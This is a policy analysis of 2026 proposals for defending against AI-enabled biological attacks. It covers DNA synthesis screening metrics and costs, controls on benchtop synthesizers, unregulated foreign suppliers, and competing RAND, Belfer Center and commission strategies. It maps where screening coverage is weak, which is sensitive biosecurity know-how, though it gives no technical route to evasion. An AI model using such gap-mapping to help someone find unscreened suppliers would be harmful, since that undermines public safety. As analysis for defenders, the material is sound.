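*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the funder Sentinel Bio, proposes numerical targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers should not be able to tell which providers might let an order through.

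These are good metrics because it is possible to miss them, but they are less demanding than they sound. If 80 percent of companies screened orders and 90 percent of those passed the tests, 72 percent of all companies would catch a dangerous order. Nearly 200 of the roughly 700 providers worldwide would not. The targets also count every company equally, though a supplier with a million orders a year matters more than one with a hundred.

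The goals also conflict somewhat. Grantees need to know which suppliers are certified, and the simplest way to tell them is a public list. But the list would also show which companies aren't certified. A government could reduce this problem by certifying nearly every company, or by publishing overall results while keeping each company's test scores confidential.

Zakaria and colleagues suggest simpler signs of progress for places where screening is new, such as the share of suppliers with a named biosecurity contact or a written procedure for suspicious orders. They also suggest recording refused orders. The number of refusals needs careful interpretation because it could rise when screening improves, when more people attempt something dangerous, or when the software flags more harmless orders.

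### False alarms and who pays for them

Computers do most of the sequence check cheaply, and the expense comes from the experts who review flagged orders and question customers. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily but the cost of experts has not, so screening now makes up a larger share of the cost of each order.

In 2009 two large suppliers proposed replacing expert review of the closest match with an automatic check against a preselected list, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics objected that it would catch less, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months. Better software has since reduced the need for human review but has not eliminated it.

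The cost is hardest on small companies. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier needs one reviewer at $150,000 a year. That adds 50 cents to each order for a company with 300,000 orders a year, but $50 for a company with 3,000, which may be more than the profit. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge that a strict rule could therefore help the largest suppliers by driving out their competitors. They recommend building up independent screening services that small suppliers can hire, with help from tax incentives.

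Free software reduces the cost of screening. SecureDNA's free system compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so customers do not have to reveal valuable designs and nobody can mine the database for dangerous sequences. IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva, provides another free tool. Someone still has to pay to keep these tools up to date, and a small supplier still needs a person who can judge the orders they flag.

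Governments could also reduce the burden of false alarms by publishing an annotated list of sequences of concern, as companies have requested for years. HHS turned down such a request in 2010, saying the science was not ready. Later reviewers worried that a public list would help attackers. NSTM-6 now gives NIST the task. This should make companies' decisions more consistent, but NIST will have to decide how much of the list to publish.

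Under the new policy, verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, in addition to the unresolved cases that suppliers report. Federal investigators could then notice a pattern across several suppliers. They will also receive many reports about ordinary research. Unless they get the staff to sort through these, the policy will move the false alarms from the companies to the government without reducing them.

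Who should pay for screening depends partly on who benefits. The supplier bears the cost, but most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy DNA. Zakaria and colleagues cite British and European analyses in which the benefits exceeded the costs. The costs in such analyses are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, and estimates of both are little more than informed guesses. Public funding can still be justified without a precise number, because a company that pays for everyone else's safety will tend to screen less than the public would want.

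### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. This saves researchers days of waiting, but no supplier sees the sequence. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, written before NSTM-6, concluded that neither national nor international rules dealt with this adequately.

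The 2024 framework focused on the sale of machines that print DNA and required manufacturers to verify their buyers. But a machine may print DNA for years after it is sold, and may change owners during that time. When HHS asked for comments on its guidance in 2022, several people pointed out that manufacturers would have to track each machine throughout its life.

NSTM-6 moves the check to the moment of use by requiring a laboratory's own printer to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. This is a sensible design because it puts the printer under roughly the same check as a commercial order. But the printer then needs a secure connection and software that its owner cannot alter, and some companies will not want to send confidential sequences to an outside system. Encrypted screening could address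 the confidentiality objection.

The policy will probably have less effect on older machines, because it works mainly through what grantees buy, and many laboratories already own a synthesizer that has no such control. A plan for benchtop machines would have to specify whether to update the older ones, replace them or wait for them to wear out, and who would pay in each case.

### Suppliers outside the rules

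The United States accounts for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have good reason to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that domestic regulation could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The estimate assumes that suppliers would apply the American standard to some of their other customers. They might, because a single procedure is simpler to run, but they could also screen only the orders that go to the United States.

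Many DNA suppliers have no American customers to lose. IBBIS has counted more than 700 DNA providers and found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of them. Some of the others may screen without saying so publicly, so the true share is probably higher than 10 percent. However, researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers.

China matters most here because it has about 34 percent of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk, and no national screening policy. But some of its largest providers, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and attest that they follow its rules, so the bigger gap is probably among smaller companies. ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of US-China talks, since it is fairly easy to verify and does not require either country to slow its work on AI. Mistrust would make it harder for the two countries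 to share information about suspicious customers, the part of screening that most depends on cooperation.

Zakaria and colleagues warn against setting the entry requirement too high, and propose that countries start with basic checks and strengthen them over time. A supplier in a country with no rules may be able to run free software and check that a customer's institution exists, but not to detect AI-redesigned proteins or combine evidence from different orders. If international standards demand everything at once, that supplier may do nothing. However, if basic checks are enough at first, a company that does only those could advertise itself as safe. Tests with published minimum scores would help buyers tell basic screening from stronger screening, and would give suppliers a reason to keep improving after meeting the first requirement.

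## Where do other experts agree with this approach, and where do they differ?

Several American organizations published advice on AI-enabled biological threats in 2026. They agree that governments should combine several imperfect defenses, and most would both screen DNA orders and watch for outbreaks. They differ more on where to spend first and how far to restrict AI. RAND's own strategy of August 18 is a useful comparison because it shares several authors with the first proceedings.

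### RAND's August strategy

RAND groups the strategy's nine mitigations by purpose:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers, so that fewer people can obtain the biological precursors of a weapon.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring in real time how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
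- Three deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks.

A person acting alone usually has to get information and materials from others, and being refused either one may end the attempt. A government can train its own scientists and make its own DNA, so RAND would try to convince it that an attack isn't worth the risk. Before attacking, a government would weigh its chance of success and the likely gain against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Attribution raises the chance of getting caught, rapid response reduces the gain, and early warning helps with both.

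This reasoning fails if governments doubt that anyone could trace an attack to them. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at the Livermore workshop in March thought deterrence of biological attacks seemed weak. They expected states to use biological agents covertly, which makes timely attribution central. They thought the necessary technology largely exists but that nobody has combined it into one system.

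RAND also limits the strategy to events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. On RAND's podcast, Guerra said the diseases behind the worst pandemics in history spread easily and killed many, but not all, of the people they infected. The strategy is therefore mainly about contagious diseases. An anthrax attack would be very unlikely to reach the threshold, because anthrax rarely spreads between people. The murders with toxins such as ricin that the Livermore participants described as somewhat common would fall below it. The participants also said that state weapons programs had traditionally threatened crops and livestock most.

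A good argument for starting with the worst case is that a rare catastrophe can cause more deaths on average than frequent small attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack that would kill 70 million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. That averages 70,000 deaths a year, compared with 100 from a smaller attack that happens every year. But the average depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well. A government that planned only for catastrophe could also be unprepared for the attacks it is most likely to face.

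For the strategy, Guerra and her coauthors chose a set of measures and argued that they reinforce each other. In the workshops, the January teams proposed options, and the May group worked out what each option would need. The strategy is a research report, a type of publication that RAND peer-reviews, while the workshop proceedings mainly record discussion.

The Livermore participants said that successive American strategies over two decades had set similar priorities, and that the core problem was a failure to carry them out. This is perhaps the best outside argument for the May workshop's task, although they were not discussing it. If they are right, the field needs budgets and clear responsibilities more than another list of measures.

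The August strategy has received more public attention than the workshops. Three days after the strategy's release, Owens (2026) covered it for Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. RAND published a webinar about it, *Managing Risks, Preserving Progress* (2026), on December 4. No official, company or scholar appears to have responded publicly to the second proceedings.

### Preventing attacks or preparing for them

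Harvard's Belfer Center assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. In its August report, the center argues that the two traditional kinds of deterrence, denial (persuading attackers that they will fail) and punishment (threatening retaliation), are increasingly insufficient against biological threats. It proposes deterrence by resilience, in which a country would detect, trace and contain an outbreak so well that an attacker could not count on gaining much. This is arguably a broad kind of denial, but it leads to a much longer list of things to build than RAND's.

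For example, the center proposes a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. It models this reserve on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines agree to provide aircraft to the military in a crisis. Major hospitals would hold contracts negotiated in advance so they could start clinical trials quickly. A trust fund for early warning would release emergency money automatically, and a new industrial policy would reduce American dependence on China for drug ingredients.

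This kind of preparation helps whatever causes an outbreak. The Livermore participants expected future pandemics to come from nature, accidents and attacks. Some experts at the June 2025 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) called such measures "no-regret" capacity because they reduce harm in many scenarios.

In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher makes the related argument that the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses is the cornerstone of defense, because today's AI tools can help people alter existing viruses but cannot invent wholly unfamiliar ones.

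Prevention looks better as the feared attack gets worse. If an attack would kill 70 million people without a response, an excellent response that saved 90 percent of them would still leave 7 million dead, equal to the confirmed toll of COVID-19. Noahpinion's December 2026 essay *AI biosecurity* adds that nobody can make the human body as secure as software, so part of the defense has to keep such weapons from existing. It quotes Kevin Esvelt, who helped run the 2024 test of DNA suppliers, as warning that vaccines would not reliably stop an attacker with good enough design tools, though he says such tools do not exist yet.

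Preparation can also fail when a country pays for excellent detection but still responds late. The Federation of American Scientists notes that BioWatch, the federal air-sampling program, raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, which undermined trust in the program. According to Buchanan and colleagues, many surveillance methods failed because officials did not know what to do with the data or who was responsible for acting on it.

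Six of the Belfer Center's 22 principal recommendations concern prevention. They include mandatory biosecurity tests before companies release high-risk AI systems, and monitoring and incident reporting afterward. The Center would pair these rules with tax credits and some liability protection for organizations that adopt strong safeguards.

RAND and the Belfer Center could probably accept most of each other's measures, so their disagreement matters mainly when money is short. Response deserves a larger share of the funding if the main danger is a natural pandemic or a state program, since access controls would do little against either. If the main danger is an individual with few resources, prevention is probably the better investment.

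### Restricting AI or using it for defense

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense presents AI as both a threat and a means of defense. The Atlantic Council, which hosts the commission, describes it as a privately funded group of former senior policymakers. In July 2026, the commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority of its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan to develop the technologies needed to prevent pandemics. It wants investment in AI that can spot unusual patterns in human, animal and plant health data, help design treatments, and distinguish natural genetic sequences from AI-generated ones.

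Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, has a similar aim. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he calls for at least as much attention to AI's defensive uses as to its dangers. He also criticizes his own work on the 2010 federal guidance for DNA suppliers. Its drafters did much more to identify dangerous sequences than to understand customers' intentions. Looking back, he would have invited people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors.

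Many Livermore participants thought AI might be the only plausible way for defenders to keep pace. They wanted faster detection, attribution and drug development, so that defensive abilities would advance more quickly than offensive ones. They also worried that heavy regulation would drive investment and talent abroad. Compliance costs that a large company can absorb may put a startup out of business.

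But AI could help both sides and still leave defenders worse off. In a 2025 RAND study, summarized in the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favors the attacker. Aveggio later helped write the August strategy. One reason for the attacker's advantage, according to the Livermore participants, is that a pathogen copies itself, while workers have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. AI can speed up vaccine design much more easily than it can speed up vaccinating a country.

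RAND and the commission both avoid extreme positions. The commission wants secure facilities for testing AI models before release. In July it pointed out that no mandatory federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model. Guerra favors managed access over blanket prohibitions. She told Owens that she would like large projects to produce biological data for curing diseases, with tiers of access for the data most open to misuse.

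Experts disagree more sharply about managed access to biological design tools. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) concludes that managed access is probably not the best measure for current tools. Without well-defined threats, nobody can say which tools need protection, who should manage access or who should receive it. The system would also be too expensive for many academic developers and make it harder for others to build on their work.

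Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, reply in effect that checking users keeps some people out and also gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. EBRC's objection about cost would be weaker if someone else paid for a platform shared by many developers. Its objection about undefined threats is harder to answer, because a shared platform would still need rules about whom to admit.

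A researcher writing in War on the Rocks warns that governments might restrict the wrong models. The researcher argues that slowing or safeguarding the leading chatbots would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the most important tools for biological design are specialized models that developers can build with a fraction of the resources a leading chatbot requires.

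That distinction is becoming less reliable. In August 2026, Owens reported that Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets. Anthropic said it did not make protein design and some other biological capabilities generally available in its most capable model. Safeguards on general models therefore matter for design as well as planning, but they do not restrict specialized models that people can download.

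Ten RAND exercises help explain why experts disagree about restricting AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

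Participants' advice depended on whether they saw AI as a "game changer" or as a "force multiplier" that makes existing attackers more effective. They also had to judge whether restricting AI models or focusing on particular attackers would achieve more. The two judgments are related, because controlling the models makes more sense if AI creates attackers whom intelligence agencies don't know to watch. If AI mainly helps groups that are already dangerous, agencies can concentrate on those groups and leave ordinary scientists alone.

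The participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. The scenario probably encouraged that answer, because it included an outbreak that prevention had failed to stop. An exercise in which investigators caught an attacker before they released a pathogen might have produced more support for monitoring AI use or screening DNA orders. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what officials would find lacking in a pandemic than of which mitigation prevents the most harm.

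Using AI for defense also requires cooperation between government and industry that restrictions do not. The commission says that AI developers need threat information from the government, and that agencies need access to advanced commercial models. Industry experts at Livermore said that classification rules keep companies from seeing data they need. A government could therefore pay for defensive AI and get little from it unless it also changed its rules on access to information.

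### Acting alone or with other countries

RAND warns that several of its nine mitigations would lose effectiveness if the United States acted alone. The most likely are those an attacker can avoid by going abroad, such as controls on open models and DNA orders. Wastewater monitoring protects the country that builds it even if its neighbors build nothing, though it gives less warning of an outbreak that starts elsewhere.

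The Livermore participants saw a gap between international norms and the institutions that should uphold them. Nearly all countries accept that biological weapons are wrong, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance. Countries designed the convention when dangerous capabilities were more concentrated in states and easier to link to particular sites and materials, but cloud laboratories and shared biological data are harder to inspect.

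Many participants supported smaller coalitions of like-minded countries, because a few governments can block agreement in a large body that works by consensus. Several preferred strong rules among capable partners over weak rules that everyone could accept. Small coalitions are a good way to develop standards for testing AI models or screening DNA, but they would leave out some of the countries that worry American officials most, and attackers could look for tools and materials there.

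Others at the workshop argued against waiting for relations with Russia and China to improve, since many of the most successful arms control agreements took shape during intense confrontation. The Belfer Center similarly recommends that the United States hold a dialogue with China on the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, modeled on earlier talks about nuclear terrorism, while continuing to compete with it in drug manufacturing and biotechnology. Both governments have an interest in keeping terrorists from acquiring biological weapons, so they could discuss that problem without trusting each other on much else.

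Progress may be easier outside formal negotiations. The Federation of American Scientists suggests scientific meetings and "Track 2" talks, in which experts from different countries meet without representing their governments. These meetings can maintain contact between countries when official relations are poor, but the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

A Noahpinion essay proposes a much less cooperative approach, in which the U.S. government and the large AI companies monitor every biology laboratory in the world, including the orders placed with each one, without relying on China. This would avoid years of negotiation. But Chinese laboratories and suppliers would have little reason to share their records with a foreign government, especially if they had something to hide. Covert monitoring might catch some of those hiding something, but it would make open cooperation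 harder.

Export controls are a more limited way to act without an agreement. War on the Rocks suggests considering them for DNA synthesis machines if other countries fail to screen orders or prevent the machines from being diverted. The threat of losing access could persuade some governments to adopt rules. It would have less effect on a country that can make its own machines, and it could encourage others to start making them.

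Changes in American policy also complicate all these proposals. The United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization, and President Trump has proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Buchanan and colleagues, many at Livermore welcomed the proposal as a bold change because Washington had long opposed a formal verification system. Skeptics pointed out that there was no public plan for it and that countries of concern could veto it.

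### Acting now or waiting for a threshold

RAND argues against waiting until the danger is undeniable, because some safeguards will take years to build, test and put into use. Guerra told Owens that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", and she argues that governments should use the remaining time to prepare.

A Noahpinion essay makes the same argument more forcefully, saying that governments should plan for what AI will be able to do by the time their defenses are ready. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but AI solved it weeks later.

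That is a striking example of an expert underestimating AI, but biology usually requires experiments, which take time however capable the model is. Expert forecasters have also overestimated AI. Before the Active Site trial, they expected it to help novices in the laboratory considerably more than it did. The two cases suggest that governments should not rely heavily on anyone's prediction of the date.

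An alternative is an "if–then" rule, which ties a response to a measurable warning sign. Participants in RAND's 2025 Paris workshop favored this kind of rule. It spares researchers from restrictions based on speculation and commits developers and governments to a response before a crisis makes agreement difficult.

Thresholds also depend on tests that keep up with the technology. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, which more than 50 experts attended, participants emphasized that testing lags behind AI development. One noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. If evidence reaches policymakers three years late and a defense takes another two years to build, the threshold has to be set about five years before the danger, so the warning sign is partly a prediction.

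As a remedy, the federation suggests a government program that would repeatedly measure how much new models help people with biological tasks, along with steady funding for laboratory studies. It lists these as options for discussion, and the roundtable's participants did not necessarily endorse them. Faster tests would shorten the delay, though a realistic trial with human volunteers will always take longer than a benchmark. Many participants still thought governments could reduce the risk without waiting for better measurements.

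If–then rules work best for measures that can take effect quickly. A company can restrict access to a model within days of a worrying test result, provided it has not released the weights. A national monitoring network or a new law takes years, so a government that waits for the test result will act too late. Early warning systems are easy to justify in advance because they also help with natural outbreaks. Tiered access to biological data also takes years to set up, but it is harder to justify in advance because scientists will have put up with the restrictions for nothing if the danger never materializes.
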